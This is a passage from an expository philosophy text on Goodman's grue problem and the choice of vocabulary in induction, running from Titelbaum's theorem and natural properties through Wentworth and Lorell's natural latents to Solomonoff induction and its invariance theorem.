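Exchanging $F$ and $G$ leaves the meaning of the evidence unchanged but swaps the two hypotheses, so a method that treats all properties alike can't favour either. Equal credence over states behaves this way. In the old vocabulary, the evidence gives "odd" a credence of 3/5 and "between 4 and 7" a credence of 2/5. In the new one, six states remain after the evidence, three odd and three between 4 and 7, so each hypothesis gets 1/2.

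The same construction works for any three independent propositions. We count the states in which only $h_1$ holds and those in which only $h_2$ holds, first where the evidence is true and then where it is false. Because the propositions are independent, there is at least one state of each kind, so if a count is too low, we can split a state until the numbers match. We then pair the states, giving both members of a pair the same $B$ properties but $F$ to one and $G$ to the other. States in which both hypotheses hold or both fail get both $F$ and $G$ or neither, respectively.

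Halpern and Koller's theorems concern numerical probabilities, whereas Titelbaum's result also covers comparisons made without numbers. System Z draws invariant conclusions without numbers, but it is not a counterexample because its premises are default rules about what is normal, while Titelbaum's evidence is only about what is the case.

### What a critic could reject

The proof needs an endless supply of logically independent properties, so that a state can always be split by some new detail. Titelbaum's example is whether an object's mass in grams has a 3 in the first decimal place, in the second, and so on. Physics may limit how precise a mass can be, but logic doesn't, and it would be hard to deny that such details exist.

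The proof's use of them is easier to object to. In the urn, the coin split the 4 and left the 1 and the 3 whole. If the coin had split every number, the odds would still have been three to two. But to allow only even splits, we must first specify which states are equal, and someone who starts from the new vocabulary would regard the ten numbers as the uneven division.

Titelbaum assumes that if a language is rich enough to display the relevant evidential relations, so is any other language that can express everything it expresses. Someone might also reject this assumption, on the grounds that a good language must have predicates that mark real similarities, as "odd" perhaps does and $F$ does not. That would block the proof, but it grants the conclusion, since it lets some properties count for more than others before any evidence comes in.

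Titelbaum takes most seriously the objection that his languages are too simple. They have finitely many names and predicates, the connectives "and", "or" and "not", and no way to say "all" or "some". The limit applies only to the evidence and the hypotheses, so the method that weighs them can use any mathematics. With finitely many named objects, "all of them are green" can also be written as a long conjunction. Still, perhaps favouring appears only with richer evidence, such as equations with adjustable parameters. If so, "this emerald is green" could never favour anything about the next emerald, and creatures with only simple evidence could have no reason to expect anything.

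### Judgement is no exception

The theorem applies to any way of weighing evidence that gives definite verdicts, whether that is looking for the best explanation, asking an experienced scientist, or going by feel, because the verdicts form a relation between pairs of hypotheses and bodies of evidence. Either the verdicts never go beyond logic, or the method favours some properties over others before it receives any evidence. Trained judgement is therefore not exempt, though philosophers often take Goodman to have shown only that a formula can't capture good inductive reasoning.

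Evidence rules out some possible worlds but doesn't rank those that remain, so any ranking must come from somewhere else. Adding background propositions to the evidence doesn't change this, because the theorem already covers evidence of any size.

We could start with rough opinions about which properties matter and which inferences are good, and adjust each to fit the other until they settle. Titelbaum proves a corollary about this process. Suppose one person begins with "green" on the list of important properties and another begins with "grue", and everything else about their starting points corresponds in the same way. If they end up with different verdicts, the result depends on where they started. If they always end up with the same substantive verdicts, the adjusting process itself must treat some properties differently from others.

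We can't learn from the evidence alone which properties deserve this treatment, because we would already need to know that to weigh the evidence. This leaves three positions for anyone who thinks that evidence supports conclusions it doesn't entail.

### Knowing the right properties without evidence

We might know a priori, by reason or intuition alone, which properties to project, and it feels that way with "grue". But excluding one odd predicate doesn't give us a general way to rank properties, and Titelbaum thinks nobody has seriously explained how we could have one.

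Our sense of which things belong together has also often been wrong. We group things by colour partly because of how our retinas work. "Odourless" must have seemed a natural property, but the chemicals that people can smell have almost nothing else in common. It took Newton and others to show that being above or below the moon makes no difference to how things move.

None of this shows that we can't know a priori which properties are the right ones. Some beliefs about this may be unavoidable, just as the belief that nature is regular may be. But believing that nature is regular wouldn't be enough, because a world of grue emeralds is perfectly regular to someone who thinks in terms of grue. We would also need to know a priori which regularities to expect.

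### Favouring that nobody can detect

Another possibility is that the world settles which properties are projectible, and therefore what our evidence favours, but we can't find out which properties those are. Titelbaum calls this hard externalism. On this view, people who happen to project the right properties reason well, even if they can't tell that those properties are the right ones. Similarly, externalists about knowledge think that reliable eyesight can justify a belief even if the person can't prove that their eyes are reliable.

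The history of science is a problem for the view that what evidence favours depends on which properties are fundamental. Anaximenes cited condensation as evidence that everything is made of air, against Thales, who thought it was water. If the true list of fundamental properties comes from quantum mechanics, then on this view what condensation favoured depended on facts that neither could have guessed. The Copernicans treated the sun as a different kind of thing from the stars, yet they seem to have been able to tell that their evidence was better than their opponents'. Our own categories are surely wrong in places too, so on this view we would be no better able than earlier thinkers to say what evidence favours.

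Titelbaum also imagines Roxy, a chemist in Lavoisier's time whose evidence favours neither the oxygen theory nor the phlogiston theory. She thinks of an experiment for which the two theories predict different results and, because oxygen is in fact a real kind, is justified in predicting the oxygen result. After doing this for many imaginary experiments, she concludes that the oxygen theory is right because it agrees with all her predictions, though she has run none of the experiments.

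This objection is weaker than the historical one. If Roxy has coherent credences, gives each theory 1/2 and thinks one of them must be true, her credence in the oxygen result of each experiment is also 1/2. She can't be confident in the predictions without already being confident in the theory. An externalist who ties favouring to probabilities can therefore avoid the problem.

### Favouring relative to a person

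Titelbaum's own answer is that evidence favours one hypothesis over another only relative to something about the person who has the evidence, which might be their language, upbringing or prior. Subjective Bayesianism is the best-known version of this view. After seeing one green emerald, someone whose prior matches the first row of the emerald table should expect the second to be green, while someone whose prior matches the second row should expect the opposite. Each can work out what the evidence favours for them, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

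This means giving up Roger White's thesis that a body of evidence allows only one rational attitude to any proposition, a thesis Liu's impermissivists also accept. In *Plausible Permissivism*, Titelbaum and Kopec separate this thesis from a claim about what the evidence supports. One could hold that the evidence supports a credence of exactly 0.7 and still count someone at 0.68 as rational, since nobody can be expected to find the exact number. Subjectivists go further and deny that evidence supports any exact credence, except in cases settled by logic.

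People often take comfort in the thought that enough evidence will bring different priors together. It can't do so here in time to be useful. Before $t$, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both give probability 1 to everything we see when we examine an emerald, so by Bayes's theorem

$$\frac{P(\text{all green} \mid \text{evidence})}{P(\text{all grue} \mid \text{evidence})} = \frac{P(\text{all green})}{P(\text{all grue})} .$$

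Observing a million green emeralds before $t$ does not change the odds of "all emeralds are green" against "all emeralds are grue". One emerald first examined after $t$ will decide between the two hypotheses, but until then people's predictions about its colour depend on their priors.

The usual complaint is that subjectivism permits crazy opinions. In 1956 the philosopher Patrick Suppes described a man who has bought grapes at the same shop fifteen times and never had rotten ones. With a strange enough prior, he could coherently assign a probability of 2/3 to getting rotten grapes next time. Titelbaum and Kopec reply that a moderate subjectivist can rule out such priors, perhaps on the grounds that these priors favour the opposite of what has happened so far. They add that ruling out some priors falls far short of ruling out all but one.

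That is a fair answer to White, but anyone who became a subjectivist because of the theorem will find it hard to use. A prior that makes the opposite of the past probable in terms of "green" may make more of the same probable in terms of $H$. To ban it, we have to say which vocabulary counts, so we again need a privileged list of properties. Titelbaum and Kopec acknowledge that Titelbaum's argument commits him to the extreme version of subjectivism, on which any coherent prior is allowed. He could call the man with the grapes very unusual, but not irrational.

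Defenders of maximum entropy give a related reply, that scientists should use whatever language their science already has. This is sound advice for a subjectivist. But when chemists in Lavoisier's day were arguing over whether to describe combustion in terms of oxygen or phlogiston, "phlogiston" was the established word, so the advice would have favoured it.

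## Natural properties as the privileged vocabulary

Goodman's own answer to the grue problem resembles the advice to use whatever language a science already has. He called a predicate entrenched to the extent that people have used it, or another predicate that applies to the same things, to make predictions. If two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict about unexamined cases, we should drop the one with the less entrenched predicates. People have made many predictions with "green" and almost none with "grue", so we should drop "all emeralds are grue".

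Only the record of use favors "green" over "grue", because every prediction about emeralds that succeeded with "green" before $t$ would also have succeeded with "grue". A community that grew up with "grue" could therefore follow Goodman's rule and expect blue emeralds. Goodman accepted that valid prediction depends on how people have described the world. His rule ranks predicates for a community, but it doesn't supply a complete language or any credences.

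### Kinds, definitions and regions

In 1969 the philosopher W. V. Quine proposed that projectible predicates are the ones that pick out kinds, and that things form a kind when they are similar enough. He attributed our innate sense of similarity to natural selection, since creatures that grouped things badly would have made bad predictions and died young. To us, a green emerald looks more like another green emerald than like a blue one, so grue things don't form a kind. Non-black things don't form a kind either, which is how Quine explained why a white shoe doesn't support "all ravens are black", even though it is an instance of the equivalent claim "all non-black things are non-ravens".

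Selection can only have removed groupings that had already failed, and if $t$ is still in the future, grue hasn't failed yet. But Quine was trying to explain why our inductions tend to work, not to refute a sceptic, and he thought the explanation could use science, including Darwin's theory. He also expected science to improve on our innate groupings, as it did when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish.

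David Lewis wanted a distinction that doesn't change as science advances. From 1983 he argued that a small number of properties, which physics aims to list, are perfectly natural and suffice to describe everything else. Any other property is more or less natural depending on how simply we can define it in terms of the perfectly natural ones. For example, Dorr and Hawthorne write in *Naturalness* that Lewis would count being negatively charged as much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. "Green" would have a long definition in the language of physics, and "grue" would have a longer one, because it would have to include definitions of green, blue and being examined before $t$.

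Lewis needed a fixed vocabulary because without one, any theory can be made simple. *Naturalness as a Constraint on Priors* (Bradley 2020) quotes Lewis's illustration, which introduces a predicate $F$ that applies to everything in worlds where a given theory is true and to nothing in other worlds. However complicated the theory is, it can then be stated as the single short axiom "everything is $F$". Lewis excluded this by allowing only predicates for perfectly natural properties in the axioms.

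This does not quite select one language. Lewis thought that the perfectly natural properties fix every other fact, and was attracted to the idea that they can occur in any combination. Dorr and Hawthorne point out that if one set of properties meets both conditions, so do the set of their negations and many other sets. The coin and the rain in Lima raised the same problem, since "heads" and "match" worked as well as "heads" and "rain".

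In 2011 Theodore Sider extended Lewis's idea from predicates to all vocabulary, including logical words such as "and" and "there is". On his view, the best language contains only expressions that carve reality at the joints, which excludes "grue". His proposal privileges a logic as well as a list of properties, but interdefinable terms are still a problem for it. Dorr and Hawthorne mention the open and closed regions of topology. We can define a closed region as the complement of an open one, or the reverse, and it is hard to believe that one of them must be the fundamental notion.

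In a 2000 book, Peter Gärdenfors started from the way people represent qualities. On his account, a conceptual space has dimensions such as hue, brightness and size, and a natural property is a convex region of it, meaning that if two points belong to the region, so does every point between them. Grue isn't a region of colour space. If we add time as a dimension, grue covers green before $t$ and blue afterwards, but this region isn't convex, because a straight line from an early green point to a late blue one can pass through late green, which is not grue.

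Convexity survives some changes of description that defeat the principle of indifference. An interval of side lengths is still an interval when we convert it to volumes. But someone could use a dimension that agrees with our hue before $t$ and exchanges green with blue afterwards. In that space, grue is convex and green isn't, so which properties are convex depends on the choice of dimensions. Gärdenfors takes the dimensions from perception and learning. Even with fixed dimensions, every interval of hue is convex, so convexity doesn't tell us how to divide the colours.

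| Proposal | What is wrong with "grue" | What the proposal selects |
|---|---|---|
| Goodman's entrenchment | People have hardly ever projected it | A ranking of predicates for each community |
| Quine's kinds | Green things and blue things are not similar enough | Groupings that science revises |
| Lewis's natural properties | Its definition in fundamental terms is too long | A basic vocabulary and a ranking of everything else |
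| Sider's joint-carving | It doesn't carve at a joint | A basic vocabulary that includes logic |
| Gärdenfors's regions | Its region isn't convex | Many overlapping properties, with no single partition |

### How we could learn which properties are natural

Titelbaum asks how we could find out which properties are natural, supposing that such properties exist and that what our evidence favours depends on them. Lewis thought that we learn this from physics, so it seems to be an empirical question. Since no observation entails that a property is natural, we would have to choose between rival lists of natural properties by asking which one the evidence favours. But we can't tell what the evidence favours until we know which properties are natural.

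By Titelbaum's theorem, any method whose conclusions go beyond logic must favour some properties before it receives the evidence. This holds even if the method works out which properties are natural while reaching those conclusions.

His example is a chemist in the late eighteenth century who wants to know whether "phlogiston" or "oxygen" stands for a natural property. On the old theory, burning things give off phlogiston, and on Lavoisier's, they combine with oxygen. The chemist could choose the word used in the best-supported theory, but which theory is best supported depends on which properties are natural. Goodman's test just favours the older word.

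Lewis also thought that natural properties are easier to refer to than unnatural ones, an idea called reference magnetism. This might suggest that the words we already have tend to stand for natural properties. Titelbaum replies that a chemist who believed all this would still have two words and no way to tell which the theory applied to.

The chemist also cannot avoid this problem through reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting a rough list of properties and rough opinions about the evidence until they fit together. By Titelbaum's corollary, the result would depend either on the starting point or on a preference built into the method.

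Chemists eventually settled the question with new evidence, but the argument assumes that the evidence is fixed. Metals gain weight when they burn, as we would expect if they take something in. Even this result needed interpretation, because some supporters of the old theory replied that phlogiston had negative weight. Most people find that reply contrived, but Titelbaum would say that this judgement needs support from something besides the evidence.

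### Naturalness as a matter for reason

Bradley agrees that we can't learn from evidence which properties are natural, but denies that we need to. He claims that, given a full description of a possible world, we can tell by reason alone which properties are perfectly natural there. If we had a shelf of physics textbooks, each describing a different possible world, we could tell from the Newtonian one that mass is perfectly natural in that world and that being a table is not. Learning that the book describes the actual world would make no difference. We need experience to learn which book is true, but we could mark the natural properties in every book beforehand.

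This breaks the circle if it is right, but Bradley leaves open exactly how we recognise the natural properties in a textbook. He also restricts the proposal to worlds with the same fundamental properties, so it gives no guidance on how to divide credence between a Newtonian world and a quantum one. This is a serious gap because the chemist had to choose between theories that differed about what exists.

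Within those limits, Bradley's rule is to describe each hypothesis in terms of perfectly natural properties and give higher priors to hypotheses with simpler descriptions. He treats green and blue as perfectly natural for illustration. "All emeralds are grue if observed before $t$, and otherwise bleen" is then a longer way of saying that all emeralds are green, so it gets the high prior of the shorter description. For two emeralds, Bradley's credences match those of Carnap's early method applied to "green", with 1/3 for each uniform case and 1/6 for each mixed one.

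Avni (2024), in *Indistinguishability as a constraint on priors*, objects that this method requires a way to measure the simplicity of a sentence, which is arguably an unsolved problem. The measure matters because it determines how fast we learn. If each uniform case gets $r$ times the credence of each mixed case, then after one green emerald the probability that the other is green is

$$\frac{r}{r+1}.$$

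With $r = 2$ this is 2/3, and with $r = 10$ it is about 0.91. We can infer only that $r > 1$ from the fact that "both green" is simpler than "one green and one blue". Carnap's rule similarly left $\lambda$ open.

Bradley thinks the idea may also help with van Fraassen's factory. To avoid questions about what manufacturers intend, he replaces the cubes with squares and imagines a world that contains nothing else. Since the area of a square seems to depend on the length of its side, and not the other way round, we should spread credence evenly over lengths. He calls this far from certain. Even if lengths are more fundamental than areas, it isn't clear why we should use the length and not its logarithm, which describes the same property on another scale.

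### Why naturalness should matter to belief

Even if we could list the natural properties, we could still ask why they should get special treatment when we form beliefs. Bradley thinks this has no further explanation, just as nothing explains why water is H₂O beyond the fact that this is what water is. He supports giving natural properties this treatment with cases such as jade. The word "jade" covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look and feel alike. Jaegwon Kim argued that because "jade" lumps the two together, we can't project it, meaning we can't generalize from some samples of jade to others. Jerry Fodor, who opposed Kim, had good reason to resist this conclusion, but he never argued that jade is projectible because it looks like one kind of thing to us.

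In his late work, Carnap restricted the admissible predicates to those tied to the senses, such as colours, which excludes "grue". Bradley replies that a person's priors would then depend on their eyes, so someone who grew infrared receptors would have to revise their priors about the world without having learned anything about it.

Hedden (2015), in *A defense of objectivism about evidential support*, offers another rival approach, which favours good explanations. He says that naturalness doesn't seem relevant when we see dark clouds and expect rain, since raining is no more natural than not raining. Bradley answers that naturalness affects only the priors, and that we expect rain because we remember what followed dark clouds before. He adds that simplicity is one of the main marks of a good explanation, which raises the question of vocabulary again. He thinks the question also arises for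 Huemer's order of explanation, which in the example of the artificial brain runs from more natural facts to less natural ones.

Shamik Dasgupta applies Goodman's grue argument to naturalness itself. Besides natural properties, there are "shmatural" ones, which stand to them as grue stands to green. Theories stated in natural terms may have some special value, but theories stated in shmatural terms have "shmvalue", and Dasgupta asks why anyone should care about one more than the other. In *Dasgupta's Detonation*, Sider (2022) replies that a proper understanding of what makes facts objective answers the challenge. Gómez Sánchez more modestly expects the importance of naturalness to rest partly on facts about us, such as our goals and the limits on what we can know. That makes its importance easier to explain, but a creature with different goals and limits might then have reason to use a different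 vocabulary.

Sider also argued that people who divide colours into "bred" and "rue", which cut across red and blue, are making a mistake even if everything they believe is true. *Naturalness Is Not an Aim of Belief* disputes this. This dispute is separate from the question of which predictions are reasonable.

### One ranking for many jobs

Lewis used the idea of naturalness for many purposes. Dorr and Hawthorne count eleven claims he made about it and ask whether any one ranking of properties could satisfy them all. They give reasons for doubt but don't conclude that no ranking could.

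For example, Lewis thought that sharing a natural property makes things similar, and also that a property is natural if it has a simple definition. These claims conflict over negation. Given any property and three things that are extremely unlike one another, at least two of the three must share either the property or its negation. So if natural properties make their instances alike, a property and its negation can't both be fairly natural. But the negation's definition is only one word longer than the property's, so by the second claim the two should be almost equally natural.

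Precise quantities cause a similar conflict. If two particles are perfect copies only when they share all their perfectly natural properties, then having an exact mass, such as 4.183748 grams, must apparently be a perfectly natural property, whatever the mass. But nothing can have two exact masses at once, so these properties can't occur in every combination, and they are very hard to refer to.

Lewis said little about how naturalness bears on induction. Dorr and Hawthorne consider ranking whole probability functions by naturalness and adopting the most natural one as a prior. This fails because one very natural function treats every coin toss as fair and independent, so anyone who adopted it could not learn about future tosses from past ones.

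They find it more attractive to average many probability functions, giving more weight to the more natural ones. This can produce learning even if none of the functions learns by itself. Suppose that we give equal weight to a function on which every toss has a 1/4 chance of heads and one on which every toss has a 3/4 chance. After one head, the probability of another is

$$\frac{\tfrac12\left(\tfrac14\right)^2 + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac34\right)^2}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34} = \frac58 .$$

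But this proposal concerns the naturalness of functions, so we can no longer tell directly from a property's naturalness whether to project it. Dorr and Hawthorne also report an argument from Brian Weatherson that a property's projectibility does not always match its naturalness. Green seems highly projectible although it is far from fundamental. Being an electron is about as natural as a property can be, but learning that some electrons do something supports the claim that all do only if we already have reason to think that electrons are a natural class. Dorr and Hawthorne suspect that Weatherson's argument oversimplifies the link between naturalness and induction, but a defender of naturalness still has to say what the link is.

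### When a language matches frequencies

A language that developed through use may have come to fit the world without anyone knowing which properties are natural. Barrett and LaCroix (2020), in *Epistemology and the Structure of Language*, work out how this could happen in one of their signalling games. A sender sees one of ten states of nature and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of ten actions. Exactly one action suits each state.

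The sender and receiver start with no idea what the signals mean. The sender has an urn for each state, containing one ball for each signal, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, containing one ball for each action. They draw balls at random to decide what to do. Whenever the action suits the state, each returns the ball and adds another of the same type, so choices that worked become more likely.

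If all ten states are equally common, the players usually end up using each signal for about half of them. In 1,000 simulations of a million rounds each, 31% produced an exact five-five split, and 79% produced either that or a six-four split. The payoffs don't favor even splits, since any division that uses both signals has the same best possible payoff. Even or nearly even splits outnumber lopsided ones, but if every division were equally likely, the two figures would be only 25% and 66%.

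The more interesting case has one state that occurs half the time and nine that occur 1/18 of the time each. In 57% of the simulations, the sender came to use one signal for the common state and the other for the nine rare ones. A speaker of this language who applied the principle of indifference to its two terms would correctly give each a probability of 1/2. Someone who applied the principle to all ten states, having a name for each, would give the common state only 1/10. In most of the other simulations, one or two rare states shared the common state's signal, so the two terms covered about 56% and 44% of cases, or 61% and 39%.

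This gives some support to Williamson's view that a vocabulary carries information about the world. But Barrett and LaCroix offer it only as an explanation of how such a match could arise, and they deny that it justifies applying the principle of indifference to natural languages. The result depends on a shortage of signals. Once people can combine words and name finer divisions, they can express many partitions, and equal credence will be wrong for most of them. The result also depends on how the players learn, since no stable language would develop if they kept a choice after every success and changed it after every failure. Even when the terms match the frequencies, the speakers have no reason to know it.

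The language that makes the principle of indifference work is also a poor guide to natural properties. It groups nine states under one word only because each is rare. The model also could not help with the grue problem, since the players only reinforce what has worked so far.

### Choosing variables for causes

Scientists looking for causes have to choose variables first, and their conclusions can depend on the choice. Peter Spirtes showed that two different sets of variables, each translatable into the other, can sometimes describe one causal system equally well. Frederick Eberhardt's *Green and Grue Causal Variables* (2016) extended the result to linear models in general.

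A bath with a hot tap and a cold tap shows the difficulty. Let $h$ and $c$ be the flows of hot and cold water. The boiler's fuel use depends on $h$, and the filling rate depends on $h + c$. We can also describe the bath by the total flow $s = h + c$ and the difference $d = h - c$. Fuel use then depends on $(s + d)/2$, and the filling rate depends on $s$.

| Variables | Causes of fuel use | Causes of filling | Causal links |
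|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ and $c$ | $h$ | $h$ and $c$ | 3 |
| $s$ and $d$ | $s$ and $d$ | $s$ | 3 |

The two descriptions differ on what causes what. Turning up the cold tap doesn't affect the fuel in the first description, while both variables affect it in the second. If $h$ and $c$ are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, so are $s$ and $d$, and no amount of passive observation would favour either description.

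Eberhardt asks how far simplicity and the possibility of intervening can help us choose. Simplicity doesn't help here, since each description needs three links. Intervening could help more, because we can change one variable and see what else changes, but what counts as changing one variable depends on the vocabulary. Raising $c$ while holding $h$ fixed changes both $s$ and $d$, and raising $s$ while holding $d$ fixed opens both taps equally. With two separate handles, $h$ and $c$ are the obvious choice, and with a single lever whose height controls the total flow, $s$ is a good one, but we know this only because we already know what the controls do. An experimenter who gives a patient a new drug often doesn't know whether it changes one thing or several.

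James Woodward, who analyses causes in terms of what would happen under interventions, proposed criteria for variable choice in the same year. We should be able to intervene on each variable in a well-defined way and set it independently of the others. The independence requirement rules out putting $h$, $c$ and $s$ in one model as three separate causes. Changing a variable should also have a definite effect, and the relationships between variables should stay stable as background conditions change.

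Total cholesterol fails the test of definite effects because it is the sum of two main components, one that raises the risk of heart disease and one associated with lower risk. If a treatment raises the total by ten points, the risk could go up or down depending on which component changed, so the components make better variables.

"Grue" fails the same test. Dyeing a stone to make it grue means dyeing it green before $t$ and blue afterwards, and the two dyes have different effects on the light it reflects. Someone who also redefined all the words for light could make the effects look uniform again, but this leads to the total translation that Norton thinks describes the same world. In practice we keep most of our vocabulary fixed and ask whether one new variable fits in with it, and Woodward's criteria help us answer that question. They assume that we want to control things, and they rank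 variables without selecting a single language, since more than one set of variables may satisfy them. We also need to know quite a lot about causes to apply them.

### When one person's hidden variables translate into another's

The proposals so far look for the right vocabulary. In 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell asked under what conditions the choice of vocabulary would make little difference, because whatever one person describes, another must have described too. They consider two Bayesian agents who explain the same observations with variables that neither can see directly, such as the bias of a coin.

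Call the agents Rosa and Tom, and divide the observations into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. In its simplest form, the theorem makes these assumptions:

- Rosa and Tom give the same probabilities to all the possible observations, and they agree on the division into $X_1$ and $X_2$.
- Tom's hidden variable $T$ accounts for every connection between the parts, so that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $T$.
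- Rosa's hidden variable $R$ does the same, and we could also work out $R$ from $X_1$ alone or from $X_2$ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable like Rosa's a natural latent. The theorem is that $R$ must then be a function of $T$, so anyone who knows the value of Tom's variable can calculate Rosa's.

The proof starts by fixing a value of $T$. The two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, are then independent, and each determines $R$. If $R$ could still take two values, $X_1$ could give one while $X_2$ gave the other, because independent quantities can take any combination of their possible values. But both must give the same value of $R$, so $R$ has only one value for each value of $T$.

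For instance, suppose a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, and Rosa and Tom see 2,000 tosses. Rosa's hidden variable is the type of coin. Given the type, the first 1,000 tosses are independent of the last 1,000, and either half identifies the type almost with certainty. Tom's variable may instead be how the weight is distributed inside the coin. Whatever his variable is, if it explains why the two halves resemble each other, it must determine the type.

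"Almost" does no harm, because Wentworth and Lorell show that the result survives small errors. In terms of entropy, the uncertainty about $R$ that remains once we know $T$ satisfies

$$H(R \mid T) \;\le\; I(X_1; X_2 \mid T) + H(R \mid X_1) + H(R \mid X_2).$$

The first term on the right measures how much connection between the parts remains once we know $T$, and the others measure how uncertain we remain about $R$ when we see only one part. If all three terms are small, so is the left-hand side.

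They also show that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions would guarantee a translation. Rosa's variable must be readable from each part alone because Tom might use $X_1$ itself as his hidden variable. He can do this because a quantity we already know can't be correlated with anything else. Rosa's variable must then be a function of $X_1$ and, by the same reasoning, of $X_2$.

Many situations have no natural latent. Suppose two forecasters each predict rain on half of all days and agree 90% of the time. All four combinations of forecasts occur, so anything we could work out from either forecast alone must be the same every day. A constant can't explain why the forecasters agree so often.

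The condition also depends on how the data are divided into parts. We could record the same 2,000 tosses by listing the first 1,000 results and then whether each later toss matches its counterpart in the first half. This record contains the same information, but its two parts are no longer independent given the type of coin. If the coin favours heads, a match is more likely when the earlier toss was heads. "Match" caused the same problem for default independence, and here too someone has to choose which parts count as separate.

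The assumption of equal predictions matters most for Goodman's problem. If Rosa and Tom give the same probabilities to everything they might observe, they already agree about the emeralds that nobody will examine until after $t$. Someone who projects green and someone who projects grue disagree about exactly those emeralds, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

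## Shortest descriptions and the choice of programming language

Lewis ranked properties by the length of their definitions in a fundamental vocabulary, which someone first has to discover. Computer science has a measure of description length that works with any general-purpose programming language, and a theorem limits how much the choice of language matters. Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964 as a theory of prediction. Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at much the same measure within a few years.

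### Programs as descriptions

We can write any hypothesis or body of data as a string of 0s and 1s. A universal machine is a computer that can imitate every other computer, given suitable instructions. Pick one, $U$, as the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print $x$:

$$K_U(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}.$$

A million 0s have low complexity because a short program can print 0 in a loop. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible results but fewer than $2^{999{,}980}$ programs shorter than 999,980 bits, so fewer than one result in a million can be printed by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the result itself.

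Solomonoff's prior gives each string the weight

$$P_U(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x} 2^{-|p|},$$

which is the probability that $U$ prints $x$ if we write its program by tossing a fair coin. (No program may be the beginning of another, or the weights could add up to more than 1.) Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so short programs count most. In fact $P_U(x)$ equals $2^{-K_U(x)}$ to within a constant factor, as *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) explains. To predict a sequence, we use a variant, $M_U(x)$, the probability that the machine's output begins with $x$. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then $M_U(x1)/M_U(x)$.

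Nobody has to list the categories in advance, as Carnap's rules require, because every pattern that a program can print already has some weight. But no program can calculate these predictions exactly. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a short version of Hilary Putnam's argument for why. For any predictor that a program can calculate, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. A program can print this sequence, but the predictor never learns it. So a predictor that learns every computable pattern can't be computable.

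### The invariance theorem

Let $V$ be another universal machine. Since $U$ can imitate any machine, there is some string $v$, an interpreter for $V$, such that $U(vp) = V(p)$ for every program $p$. Solomonoff called this string the "translation instructions". If $p$ is the shortest program for $x$ on $V$, then $vp$ is a program for $x$ on $U$, so

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + |v| .$$

In the same way, an interpreter $u$ for $U$ on $V$ gives $K_V(x) \le K_U(x) + |u|$. The two complexities therefore never differ by more than the length of the longer interpreter, whatever $x$ is. (*The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) uses the sum of the two lengths, which also works.) Adding an interpreter to every program in the sum that defines the prior gives the matching bound

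$$2^{-|v|}\,P_V(x) \;\le\; P_U(x) \;\le\; 2^{|u|}\,P_V(x).$$

McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, call the corresponding bound for $M_U$ "surprisingly strong" and compare it with a pair of coins. Suppose one coin is fair and the other lands heads 51% of the time. The second coin is $1.02^n$ times as likely as the first to give $n$ heads in a row, and this ratio grows without limit. But the ratio between two of Solomonoff's priors stays within fixed limits on every string, however long. The principle of indifference gives no such bound, since we could bring the probability from Laplace's rule as close to 0 or 1 as we liked by splitting colours.

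However, the bound depends on choosing the machines first. Sterkenburg points out that if we fix two machines and then look at longer and longer strings, the difference in complexity per bit goes to zero, but if we fix the string first and then choose the machines, the difference can be as large as we like.

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* illustrates this with a string $s$ of a million coin tosses and two machines. On an ordinary machine, $s$ has a prior of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. The second machine prints $s$ if its program is "0"; if the program starts with "1", it runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. It is just as universal as the first, but it gives $s$ a prior of more than 1/2.

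### What a hundred bits can do

Suppose that we are watching a sequence of bits and have two hypotheses, that they are the binary digits of $\pi$ and that they are coin tosses. In a programming language with $\pi$ built in, each hypothesis takes 30 bits to write. In a second language that lacks $\pi$, the shortest way to write the $\pi$ hypothesis is to add a 100-bit interpreter for the first language, so that hypothesis takes 130 bits and the coin hypothesis still takes 30.

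Each digit that matches $\pi$ doubles the odds in favour of the $\pi$ hypothesis, because the digit has probability 1 under that hypothesis and 1/2 under the coin hypothesis.

| Digits seen, all matching $\pi$ | Odds of $\pi$ against coin tosses, $\pi$ built in | Odds without $\pi$ built in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 1 to $2^{90}$ (about $10^{27}$) |
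| 100 | $2^{100}$ to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 120 | $2^{120}$ to 1 | about a million to 1 |

After ten digits, one person is nearly sure that the digits come from $\pi$, and the other is nearly sure that they come from coin tosses. After 120 digits, both are nearly sure of $\pi$. Their odds still differ by a factor of $2^{100}$, but this no longer affects what they expect to see next. If each language needed a 100-bit interpreter for the other, switching languages could make one hypothesis 100 bits longer and its rival 100 bits shorter, so the odds could differ by a factor of as much as $2^{200}$.

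Sterkenburg gives a general bound on the loss from a poor starting point. A predictor loses $-\log_2 q$ bits whenever it gave probability $q$ to the bit that came next, so a fifty-fifty guess loses 1 bit. A mixture that gives a hypothesis the weight $w$ always gives the data at least $w$ times the probability that the hypothesis gives them, so its total loss never exceeds the hypothesis's by more than $-\log_2 w$. In the example, a person who lacks $\pi$ loses at most as much as 130 fifty-fifty guesses would, even if the sequence goes on forever.

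The amount of data needed to overcome a 100-bit handicap depends on how much the hypotheses' predictions differ. If the hypotheses are "the coin is fair" and "the coin lands heads 51% of the time", each toss provides about 0.0003 bits of evidence on average, so overcoming the handicap takes about 350,000 tosses.

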